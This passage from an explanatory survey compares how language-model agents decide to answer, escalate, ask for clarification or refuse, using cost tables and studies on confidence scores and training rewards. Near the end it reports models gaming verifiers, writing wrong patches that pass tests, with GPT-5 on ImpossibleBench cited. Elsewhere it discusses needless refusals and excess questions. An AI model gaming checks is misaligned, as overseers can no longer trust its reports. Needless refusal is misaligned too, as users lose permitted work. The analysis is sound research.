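| Self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 | 22.9% |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 | 9.0% |
| Group deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 | 4.3% |
| None of them | – | – | 7.6% |

For 7.3% of the 4,181 problems, no procedure found a solution. Replacing direct solving with self-correction takes about 130,000 extra tokens for each additional problem solved. Replacing self-correction with either of the two procedures that use the most tokens takes about 5.5 million. An operator would therefore want to use those two only for the 13% of problems that need them.

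To test whether the model could identify these problems, the researchers asked it how likely its direct answer was to be correct. This score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88. The researchers then used it to look for more specific groups of problems. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged problems that belong to the group, averaged over possible thresholds. The middle column shows the average precision expected from flagging problems at random.

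| Group of problems | Share of all problems | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The direct answer is wrong | 43% | 0.90 |
| Direct solving fails and another procedure works | 36% | 0.77 |
| The planner, executor and reviewer are the cheapest that work | 9% | 0.17 |
| Only group deliberation works | 4% | 0.10 |

The score is still about twice as good as chance at finding problems that need an expensive procedure. But if an operator used it to decide when to call the planner, executor and reviewer, about five in six flagged problems would not need them.

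Problems on which a model has low confidence can call for different responses. The researchers also asked the model to estimate its chance of success before it answered, and on 29 problems it gave less than 20%. Direct solving worked on 14% of these. Self-correction was the least resource-intensive procedure that worked on 28%, the planner, executor and reviewer on 24%, and group deliberation on 10%. None of these procedures worked on the other 24%. High confidence was much more informative, since direct solving worked on 97% of the problems where the model gave itself at least an 80% chance.

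The model estimated each procedure's chance of success separately. Choosing a procedure by these estimates, minus a penalty for tokens, solved about as many problems as a simple rule based on one confidence score, but used about 18% more tokens.

### Escalating too little or too much

A system under-escalates when it chooses a procedure that uses fewer resources than the problem needs, and over-escalates when it chooses one that uses more. Yang and colleagues also count any attempt at a problem that no procedure solved as over-escalation, because refusing would have used no resources. They compared several ways of choosing a procedure.

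| How the system chose | Solved | Average tokens | Under-escalated | Over-escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the problem's difficulty rating | 65.0% | 28,900 | 27% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b read the problem and chose | 73.8% | 71,300 | 18% | 33% |
| The same, with costs and examples in the prompt | 78.3% | 88,600 | 13% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B read the problem and chose | 82.5% | 279,800 | 6% | 71% |
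| Confidence gate | 78.0% | 45,000 | 14% | 42% |
| Always self-correct | 78.5% | 47,600 | 13% | 64% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 92.4% | 101,100 | 0% | 0% |

The simple rule, called the confidence gate, has the model solve a problem directly if it gives itself at least a 70% chance of being right before answering, and self-correct otherwise. The gate escalates unnecessarily more often than gpt-oss-120b does when it chooses a procedure itself, but each mistake wastes few tokens because the gate never uses the two procedures that consume the most. It wasted an average of 14,800 tokens per problem, compared with 37,100 for gpt-oss-120b and 196,200 for Gemma 3 27B.

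Much of the gate's success comes from having a good default, self-correction. Self-correcting on every problem solves two more of the 423 problems than the gate does and uses only about 6% more tokens. The gate fell back on self-correction for 94 problems where it had no usable confidence estimate, mostly because the model started solving the problem instead of giving a number. Before adopting an elaborate policy, an operator should therefore compare it with the best fixed one.

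The gate solved 14.4 percentage points fewer problems than the best choice in hindsight. No policy could match that choice by prediction alone, because the choice depends on knowing the results, including lucky ones. But a system with a perfect check could solve the same problems by trying the procedures in order and stopping at the first answer that passed. If each procedure used its average number of tokens, this would take about 196,000 tokens per problem, and somewhat more in practice because harder problems take longer. That is less than a third of the tokens needed to use group deliberation every time. As in the earlier comparison, a good check reduces the need for accurate predictions.

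All four procedures ran on the same model, so the study doesn't test escalation to a stronger one, which might have knowledge that gpt-oss-120b lacks. It doesn't test clarification either, because every problem was complete.

The best default and the quality of the confidence score also depend on the subject. On a set of biology questions, gpt-oss-120b solved 19% directly, 30% with self-correction and 74% with group deliberation, so self-correction would be a poor default there. Its confidence in its direct answers to those questions had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B.

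### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

When a question is both ambiguous and hard, a model has to decide between asking the user to clarify and refusing. If it samples several answers and they disagree, the question may have several meanings, or the model may be guessing.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether a model could use its own sampled answers to decide whether to answer a question, ask for clarification or abstain. The method, belief-augmented generation, samples ten answers and puts them in a second prompt, where the model makes that decision. The test used 1,832 AmbigQA questions and six models, from OLMo 2 7B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. Without the method, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions.

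Accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points with the best prompt for each model and a second round of sampling after any clarification. But the accuracy figure excludes abstentions, so some of the gain came from skipping hard questions. The next table groups the questions by what the model first chose to do. "Right by default" is the share it answered correctly when it could not ask or abstain.

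| Choice | Qwen3-14B: right by default | Qwen3-14B: ambiguous | Gemini 2.5 Flash: right by default | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 68.5% | 53.7% | 67.3% | 53.6% |
| Ask | 16.5% | 61.3% | 33.5% | 63.9% |
| Abstain | 12.2% | 53.8% | 19.5% | 45.1% |

Both models were good at separating questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but much worse at deciding which of the rest were ambiguous. About 58% of all the questions were ambiguous, and the share was only slightly higher among those the models asked the user to clarify. When the samples named different actors for one role, a model sometimes made up film adaptations and asked which one the user meant.

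Asking for clarification would often not have helped. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a version of each question with the ambiguity removed, its accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Gemini's rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, presumably because it had learned more of the answers.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a more direct test. Its example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned both answers needs to find out which film the user means, while a model that has learned only one has nothing to choose between. The paper therefore distinguishes the ambiguity of the question from its ambiguity for a particular model, which depends on how many of the valid answers the model has learned.

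Their method, CircleClar, estimates this number in four steps:

1. The model lists every plausible answer, six times over, and the system merges the duplicates.
2. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film?"
3. The model answers each specific question ten times.
4. The system keeps an answer if it is the most common reply to its own question and appears at least six times.

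The system refuses if no answers remain, answers if one remains, and asks the user to clarify if two or more remain. It should usually eliminate a guess about an imaginary film, because the model is unlikely to give the same name consistently.

The researchers tested two Qwen3 models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. In most settings, CircleClar chose the right response more often than direct prompting or belief-augmented generation, which usually did little better than always giving the same response. Explaining the rule in the prompt, without building the list of answers, brought little consistent improvement.

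The comparison somewhat favours CircleClar because the researchers decided which response was right using a method close to CircleClar's own test. They counted the reference answers that the model gave reliably when they asked a specific question. CircleClar's advantage also shrinks with stronger models. For GPT-5.5 on 100 carefully checked questions, an earlier method called ICE recovered the set of known answers better, with an F1 score of 78% against CircleClar's 69%, although the researchers had tuned ICE's threshold for each model and dataset.

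CircleClar can't detect a model's confident errors. If a model always names the same wrong actor for the 1967 film, that answer passes the test, and if no other answer remains, the system gives it to the user without a warning. An agent therefore needs a separate estimate of whether its answer is correct.

The rule for a single answer is also questionable. Suppose a model knows that there are two films but can name the actor only for the 2016 one, and the user is equally likely to mean either. Using the losses from the export-bug comparison (100 for a wrong answer, 25 for a refusal and 6 for a question), answering at once has an expected loss of 50. Asking has an expected loss of 6 + 0.5 × 25 = 18.5, because the model can refuse if the user means the older film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out meanings that a model recognises but has no answer for. Replying "In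 the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson" may be better still, since the user can see which film the answer is about.

An agent with tools can also look things up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's planned actions under several interpretations of the user's goal. If the plans differ, the uncertainty is about the user's goal, so the agent should ask. If the agent is unsure what to do even under a single interpretation, the uncertainty is about the world, so it should check the facts.

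Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, add the case of a request that nobody can satisfy. In their scheme, an agent acts if one action is acceptable under every interpretation. If each interpretation has an acceptable action but no single action fits them all, it asks. If no action satisfies the request, it proposes the smallest permitted change to the request. The models they tested often asked or proposed a change when an acceptable action was already available, so encouraging a model to ask more could make this worse.

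### Separating the estimates from the rule

A model can assess a situation correctly and still do the wrong thing. To prevent this, Sun proposes separating the system into three parts. The first estimates quantities such as the chance that the agent has enough information to act. The second is a fixed rule that turns those estimates into a choice, and the third carries out that choice. When something goes wrong, a developer can see which part failed, as with the scheduling assistant that detected the missing duration but asked for the start time.

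In another of the April 2026 experiments, Granite 4 Micro had to decide whether the passages it had retrieved were enough to answer a question. It started with three passages and could ask for more twice, up to a total of nine. For 50 questions, the answer was not in the first three passages but was in the full set of nine. When one prompt covered both the assessment and the decision, the system kept searching until it had the answer on 14% of these questions. That rose to 88% when the model only judged whether the passages were sufficient and the system used a fixed threshold to decide whether to continue. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 12% and 86%.) In 64% of the single prompt's failures on these questions, the model wrote that the answer was missing but stopped searching anyway.

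When the first three passages already contained the answer, the system asked for more only 0.62 times on average, out of a maximum of two. This is better evidence that the threshold made good decisions than the success rate is, because always asking for more passages would have succeeded on all 50 questions.

A third experiment shows the value of keeping records outside the model. The task was to find a person in a directory of 200 from a partial description by asking for another detail, opening a profile or rejecting a candidate. In the hardest version, opening the wrong profile also ruled out two other people. The system with explicit estimates succeeded every time, while the prompted model succeeded 35% of the time, even with the decision rule in its prompt. According to Sun, the prompted model didn't have the updated set of candidates. In an easier version, where the prompt contained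 the necessary information, adding the rule was enough for 100% success. Keeping an accurate record may therefore matter more than taking the decision away from the model, especially for models much stronger than Granite 4 Micro.

Each decision also needs its own confidence estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent may be overconfident about its final answer and underconfident about whether it needs a tool, or the reverse. The two mistakes also have different consequences, so the survey recommends calibrating each estimate separately and giving each its own threshold.

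### Trying each response from the same point

The most direct way to compare responses is to try them all from the same situation. *Agents' Last Doubt* (October 2026) does this in simulated environments. At each decision point, the researchers copy the environment, take each permitted action for one turn and then let the same agent continue. They record whether the agent succeeds, what the interaction costs and whether the agent makes a critical error, then train a model to predict all three for each action. The model therefore estimates how useful each response is, as well as how likely the agent is to fail.

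*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reruns agents to observe the effects of different interventions. An agent can act on the available information, gather more evidence, ask the user or escalate to a person. The improvement from the predictor was less conclusive when the researchers resampled whole families of tasks, so it may not work as well on unfamiliar ones.

No study appears to compare attempting, decomposing, escalating, asking and refusing on the same tasks. Such a comparison is difficult partly because researchers can copy a repository at any point but have to simulate users and maintainers, so the results for asking and escalating depend on how realistic the simulated people are.

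### A combined procedure

The methods described so far can be combined into one procedure. It is a synthesis, and no study has tested it as a whole.

1. List the plausible interpretations of the request and the missing information. Look up whatever is available without changing anything.
2. Check whether any action could satisfy the request. If none could, explain why and propose a change to it.
3. If the remaining interpretations call for different actions, compare the cost of asking with the cost of proceeding on a stated assumption.
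4. For each available response, estimate its own chance of success and the chance that a check would catch a failure. Where there is no usable estimate, fall back on the response with the best record on similar tasks.
5. Rule out any response that would exceed a budget or a permission, or that risks irreversible damage in an unfamiliar situation. Choose the one with the lowest expected cost from those that remain.
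6. Work until a check fails, a new fact changes the estimates, the budget runs out or the next action can't be undone. Then update the record and choose again, but don't repeat a failed response unless something relevant has changed.

An agent can skip most of this for a small, reversible task with a good test, because the estimates would take more effort than a failed attempt.

### The procedure applied to the export bug

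The user reported that the CSV export has sometimes dropped the last row since the March release. The agent first reads the code and finds that all three exports share one function, so it doesn't need to ask which export is affected. It also finds that since March the export has omitted blank rows at the end of a table, and that several exports can run at once. The missing row could therefore be a blank row left out on purpose, or data lost when two exports collided.

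These two possibilities need different patches, but the agent can probably find out which is correct by running the export, which costs less than interrupting the user. In the earlier cost comparison with a check, decomposition had the lowest expected cost, at 12.9, so the agent starts by reproducing the fault as a separate subtask. It exports a table whose last row contains data. The row never disappears when the export runs alone, but it disappears in about 1 export in 20 when another export is running.

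The agent now knows that the fault is real and intermittent, which is harder to fix than the average bug. Suppose its record gives it a 45% chance of fixing such a fault and gives a stronger model 90%. A test of 45 exports would catch about 90% of useless patches. As before, handing the problem over unsolved costs 17 instead of 25 if the maintainer also gets the script and the test. A wrong patch therefore costs an average of 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 100 = 25.3. Leaving out what the agent has already spent, the choice looks like this:

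| Response | Cost of the work and the check | Chance of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue alone | 7 | 0.45 | 20.9 |
| Escalate to the stronger model | 13 | 0.90 | 15.5 |
| Stop and hand over the script and test | – | – | 17 |

The agent switches to escalating and passes on the script, the test and its observations. This choice depends on more than its own chance of success. If the stronger model had an 80% chance instead of 90%, escalating would have an expected cost of 18.1, and the agent should stop and hand over its work, even though its own chance would still be 45%.

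Suppose the stronger model returns a patch that passes all 45 exports, along with a command that would resend every file exported since March to the customers. Nobody can recall those files once they are sent, so the agent submits the patch but lets the user decide whether to run the command. It also mentions that the export still omits blank rows at the end, in case the user wants those back. If the patch had failed the test without revealing anything new, the agent would have stopped and given the maintainer the failed patch with the rest of its work.

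The stronger model's 90% success rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If it comes from 18 successes in 20 similar cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Escalating is better than stopping only above about 84%, so 20 cases are too few to show which option is best. The mistake would be fairly small, though, because even at 68%, the expected loss from escalating would be only about 4 higher than from stopping.

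An operator could replace most of these estimates with a fixed sequence in which the agent attempts the fix, runs the test, escalates once if the test fails, and then hands over its work. The full procedure is worth using only if it does better than that sequence on the operator's own tasks.

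## Training models to make the choice

The combined procedure applies rules to a model that has already been trained. A developer can also train the model to choose between answering, asking and refusing, but ordinary training and testing encourage it to guess.

### Why models learn to guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) points out that refusing never scores higher than guessing under this system. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while a refusal scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this scoring. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a bad patch.

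Benchmark scoring affects training indirectly, because developers use the scores to decide which data, methods and models to keep. Reinforcement learning can apply the scoring directly. A model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For maths and code, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) measured how often models refused AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning on maths. The share refused fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and by 17 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

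The errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the OpenAI paper, proves that some errors are unavoidable at this stage even if the text contains no mistakes. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model can be expected to invent dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to refuse instead, but not if a refusal scores the same as a wrong date.

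### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores, on average,

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero, the score for refusing, when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen threshold $t$, the tester sets $t = L/(1+L)$ and solves for the penalty:

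$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A guess with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so refusing, which scores 0, is better. A guess with an 80% chance scores +0.2, so answering is better. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The formula and the later version give 3.) This is Chow's rule with points in place of costs. Compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the same ratio as in the export-bug example, where a refusal costs 25 and a wrong patch costs 100.

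The instructions for each question would state the penalty, so that a model could guess when errors are free and refuse when they are expensive. Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. They first had each model answer every question twice and refuse if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would have counted it as a step backwards. When the prompt stated the scoring, the method beat a single answer for every model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of refusing.)

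With a single answer, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from training with the penalty.

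### Objections to the penalty

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't make the problem disappear, because some questions will always lack an available answer and the old scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails. They also argue that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program with a database of known answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent a fact. Such a program would be useless for most work, so the example doesn't show how much helpfulness a general assistant would have to give up to avoid hallucinating.

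Developers have also made models refuse more often without any change to the leaderboards. GPT-5-mini scores slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy but makes far fewer errors because it refuses more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less. Scoring is therefore only one influence on what developers build. Kalai and colleagues claim only that current benchmarks make further progress difficult, which is compatible with these examples.

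The right penalty also depends on the use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm but one about how many people a lift can carry might kill someone. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary confidence threshold is fair if the question states it, and that one model could then be the best at every threshold. Real users rarely state one, so the operator has to supply it or the model has to infer it.

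A more basic limit is that the scheme recognises only right answers, wrong answers and refusals. It counts clarifying questions as refusals, along with partial answers that leave out the doubtful parts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave ambiguous requests out of their analysis. The penalty could teach an agent to stop guessing about blank rows, but not to ask about them.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

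A developer can instead have the model state its confidence $q$ with each answer and grade both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average if the model says 70%, and 0.40 if it says 100%. The reward also increases with $p$, so the model still gains by finding a better answer. With the Brier score alone, it could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

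Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and reported that it was much better calibrated than when trained with a reward for correctness alone, and no less accurate. The model always answers, so the method doesn't by itself cause needless refusals.

Li and colleagues object that a low-confidence answer can leave the user with a longer wait and a warning they can't act on. That is a fair criticism of a chatbot with no other options, but an agent that can escalate or ask needs the confidence score to decide when to do so. Its operator can also change the threshold without retraining the model. However, the model gives the score only after its answer, and a system needs an estimate before it starts. Hathidara's agent comes closer to this because it learned to state its chance of success at each step.

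### Rewarding refusals

Another approach is to include unanswerable tasks in training and reward the model for refusing them. Li and colleagues tested this as a baseline. They trained Qwen3 models on maths, then added reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks, some answerable and others with missing information or false premises. Maths accuracy didn't fall, and the 14-billion-parameter model refused 47.2% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, up from 45.2%.

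The same training had a larger effect on the 4-billion-parameter model when it was prompted to abstain where appropriate. It refused 43.1% of all questions, up from 34.9%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 85% to 78%, so about half of the extra refusals were needless.

Fine-tuning on written examples of refusals made this problem worse. Li and colleagues trained models on about 23,000 unanswerable problems with worked refusals, mixed with about 57,000 answerable maths problems. These models were better at refusing unanswerable questions than models trained with the researchers' own method, but the 14-billion-parameter model got 76.7% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for their method. When the prompt included an instruction to abstain, the scores were 68.1% and 84.0%.

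### Rewarding concise reasoning

In September 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* introduced SURE, a reward for stopping once the reasoning has found that a question lacks a necessary detail. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5c - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

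where $c$ is 1 for a right answer or a justified refusal. Suppose the model notices the gap in sentence 10, reasons for another 30 sentences and then refuses. It earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it refuses immediately after sentence 10, it earns 1.

The researchers trained three reasoning models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training tasks were unanswerable. The researchers compared SURE with two rewards. The first scored only correctness and counted justified refusals as correct, and the second did the same but subtracted points for length.

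| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 1,261 |
| Correctness only | −2 points | 1,170 |
| Correctness minus length | −9 points | 243 |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 |

All three rewards made the models refuse more of the unanswerable questions. SURE's average improvement is 14.7% in the abstract but 17.5 percentage points in the text. Rewarding correctness alone also helped, with a slightly smaller loss of accuracy, so much of the improvement probably comes simply from including unanswerable tasks in training. SURE's clearer benefit is that it shortens reasoning by an average of 44% across answerable and unanswerable questions, without the accuracy loss caused by a plain length penalty.

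In both training and testing, the main prompt warned the models that information might be missing. Few users would include such a warning, and it may explain some of the models' refusals.

### Comparing two solutions

Li and colleagues' own method trains a model to judge reasoning before training it on maths. They collected solutions to 8,556 problems from three Qwen3 models and paired solutions to the same problem, some from the same model and some from different models. In about 13,000 pairs, a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong, so that model size would be a poor guide to quality. A much larger Qwen3 model compared each pair eight times, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least five verdicts agreed. The model being trained learned to reproduce about 70,000 of these comparisons, including the reasons given, and then went through the usual maths training.

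The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter model without an instruction to abstain.

| Training before reinforcement learning on maths | Maths accuracy | Unanswerable questions refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 maths solutions | 67.2% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| About 80,000 maths solutions | 65.9% | 49.8% | 92.1% |
| Comparisons, then about 10,000 maths solutions | 69.4% | 51.8% | 92.5% |

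Training on the comparisons improved both maths and refusal, with almost no increase in needless refusals. But the second row is a fairer baseline because it has a similar amount of training data. Against that baseline, the gain in refusals falls from 6.6 points to 2. At 4 billion parameters, the larger set of maths solutions produced more justified refusals than the comparisons did, and at 3 billion it was better on maths too. The method may need a fairly capable starting model. Even the best model in the table answered nearly half of the questions it should have refused.

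Li and colleagues argue that comparing solutions teaches a model to monitor its own reasoning, whereas rewarding refusals teaches it to follow an instruction to refuse. As evidence, they note that models trained on refusal rewards do worse without that instruction. This drop was larger than for their own method at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but smaller at 14 billion. The model also sees the correct answer during the comparisons, but it doesn't have that answer when it later judges its own work.

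### Learning to ask from simulated replies

Developers often train assistants on people's choices between two possible replies. A person comparing replies to "Who played Annie?" may prefer one that names an actress to one that asks which film the user means, because the clarifying question doesn't yet provide anything useful. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead judge each reply by how the conversation ends.

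For each interpretation of the request, a simulated user answers the clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the method scores that answer against what the user wanted. If half of the users mean the 1982 film and half mean the 1999 one, naming the 1982 actress satisfies only half of them. Asking first could satisfy nearly all of them if the model can answer for both films, so the question becomes the preferred reply in the training data. Asking gains nothing if the model can't answer for either film, so the score also reflects what the model can do with the user's reply.

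On ambiguous factual questions, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score about 5% higher than when the preferences depended only on the conversation so far. They also trained models to choose between asking and answering, and the accuracy of those choices improved by about 3%. These gains are modest, and they come from small, older models and simulated users, who never ignore a question. CLARITI was instead trained to ask about details that users can supply.

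### Learning from escalated tasks

In an ordinary cascade, the weaker model learns nothing from the requests it escalates to the stronger one, so it escalates similar requests again. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Inter-Cascade, first described in September 2025. When the stronger model solves an escalated request, it also writes general advice for similar ones. The system stores the request, answer and advice, then adds the two most similar stored cases to the weaker model's prompt for each new request. The weaker model's weights don't change, so the method works even with models that only their developers can retrain.

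Wu and colleagues tested the cascade with stored advice using two old models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table compares it with the same kind of cascade without stored advice. The last column is an estimate based on the rates they report.

| Questions | Requests escalated | Weaker model's accuracy | Accepted answers from the weaker model that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
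| GSM-Symbolic (maths) | 59% → 31% | 15% → 48% | 26% → 60% |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 46% → 32% | 22% → 39% | 33% → 50% |
| MetaMath (maths) | 49% → 24% | 35% → 58% | 56% → 71% |
| NASA history | 27% → 23% | 66% → 67% | 75.5% → 75.4% |

The cost of model calls fell by 30% to 52% on the maths questions and by 16% on the history questions. Stored advice should help most on the maths sets because they contain many variations of the same problems. Without the advice, and with only the earlier questions and answers in its prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on NASA history fell to 28%.

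The cascade wasn't always a good substitute for the stronger model. On GSM-Plus, Gemini 2.0 Flash alone got 74% right, while the improved cascade got 58% right on the questions it answered.

An operator has to re-estimate the escalation threshold after this kind of learning, because the old one was set for a weaker model. Suppose the model originally accepted 400 of 1,000 requests and got 40 wrong, an error rate of 10%. With advice, the same threshold might let it accept 600 and get 36 wrong, an error rate of 6%. The operator could then lower the threshold so that the model escalates fewer requests. But if the advice raised the model's confidence more than its accuracy, it might get 90 of the 600 wrong, an error rate of 15%.

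Wu and colleagues prove that the risk falls at a fixed threshold if the model accepts at least as many requests and makes fewer errors among them. That assumes the improvement an operator needs to check. On the history questions, the model accepted more answers without becoming more accurate on them, and it stayed below the 80% accuracy that the threshold was meant to secure. (The settings made this a weak guarantee, since they allowed up to a 70% chance of missing the target.)

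The stronger model's record needs updating too. Once the weaker model can handle the easier escalations, the remaining ones are harder, so an old 90% success rate may be too optimistic. The operator should also check a random sample of the requests the weaker model answers itself, because looking only at escalated requests would miss those errors.

### How these rewards can go wrong

A bonus for asking questions can make a model ask too many. In the export-bug example, a question takes 6 units of the user's time and a wrong patch takes 100, so a question is 0.06 times as bad as an error. A bonus of 0.10 per question would outweigh that, so the model would gain from every question, even one whose answer changes nothing. If training rewards only the final result, the model still gains by asking a question that raises its chance of success from 90% to 91%. If the reward also subtracts 0.06 per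 question, the model gains only when asking raises that chance by more than 6 percentage points. The arithmetic predicts that a bonus would lead to needless questions, but none of these experiments measured this effect. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned models did refuse too often.

A heavy penalty for errors could also make a model refuse everything. At a penalty of 3, four frontier models would have scored higher on SimpleQA by never answering. A model that stops answering during training gets no feedback on which answers would have been right, so it may never start answering again. This is also a prediction. Mixing in tasks with no penalty, where the best policy is always to answer, should reduce the risk.

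If the reward comes from a verifier, the model may learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the task. Suppose a test accepts 20% of wrong patches. With a penalty of 3 for a rejected patch, the model gains on average by submitting a patch that has more than a 75% chance of passing, which means more than about a 69% chance of being right. If the test accepts half of all wrong patches, the required chance of being right falls to 50%. The model gains even more by learning to write wrong patches that pass. GPT-5's behaviour on ImpossibleBench shows that models do exploit tests this way, although that experiment didn't isolate the training that caused it.

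Model judges have weaknesses that a reward could reinforce. When Li and colleagues used their large Qwen3 model to evaluate pairs of finished solutions, it favoured the second one by 22 percentage points. They corrected for this and had randomised the order in the training pairs. SURE has a different loophole, because a model can raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later instead of stopping sooner. The researchers checked for this and found that the models shortened their reasoning and first mentioned the missing information at about the same point or earlier.

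Labels of what a model can do go out of date as it improves. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% on maths before their training and 69.4% afterwards. If a developer had labelled every initial failure as a task to refuse, roughly 40% of those labels would have been wrong by the end. Such labels would probably cause needless refusals, but Li and colleagues did not test this, because they trained on questions that nobody could answer as stated. Labels for those questions stay valid as the model improves, but they teach it to recognise defective questions rather than sound ones that are too hard for it.

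Rewarding accurate confidence avoids outdated labels during training, because each label comes from the current model's latest attempt. The model's confidence estimates can still become outdated after release. If an operator gives the model a debugger it never had in training, its stated 45% chance of fixing an intermittent export bug may be too low, leading it to escalate bugs it could now fix.
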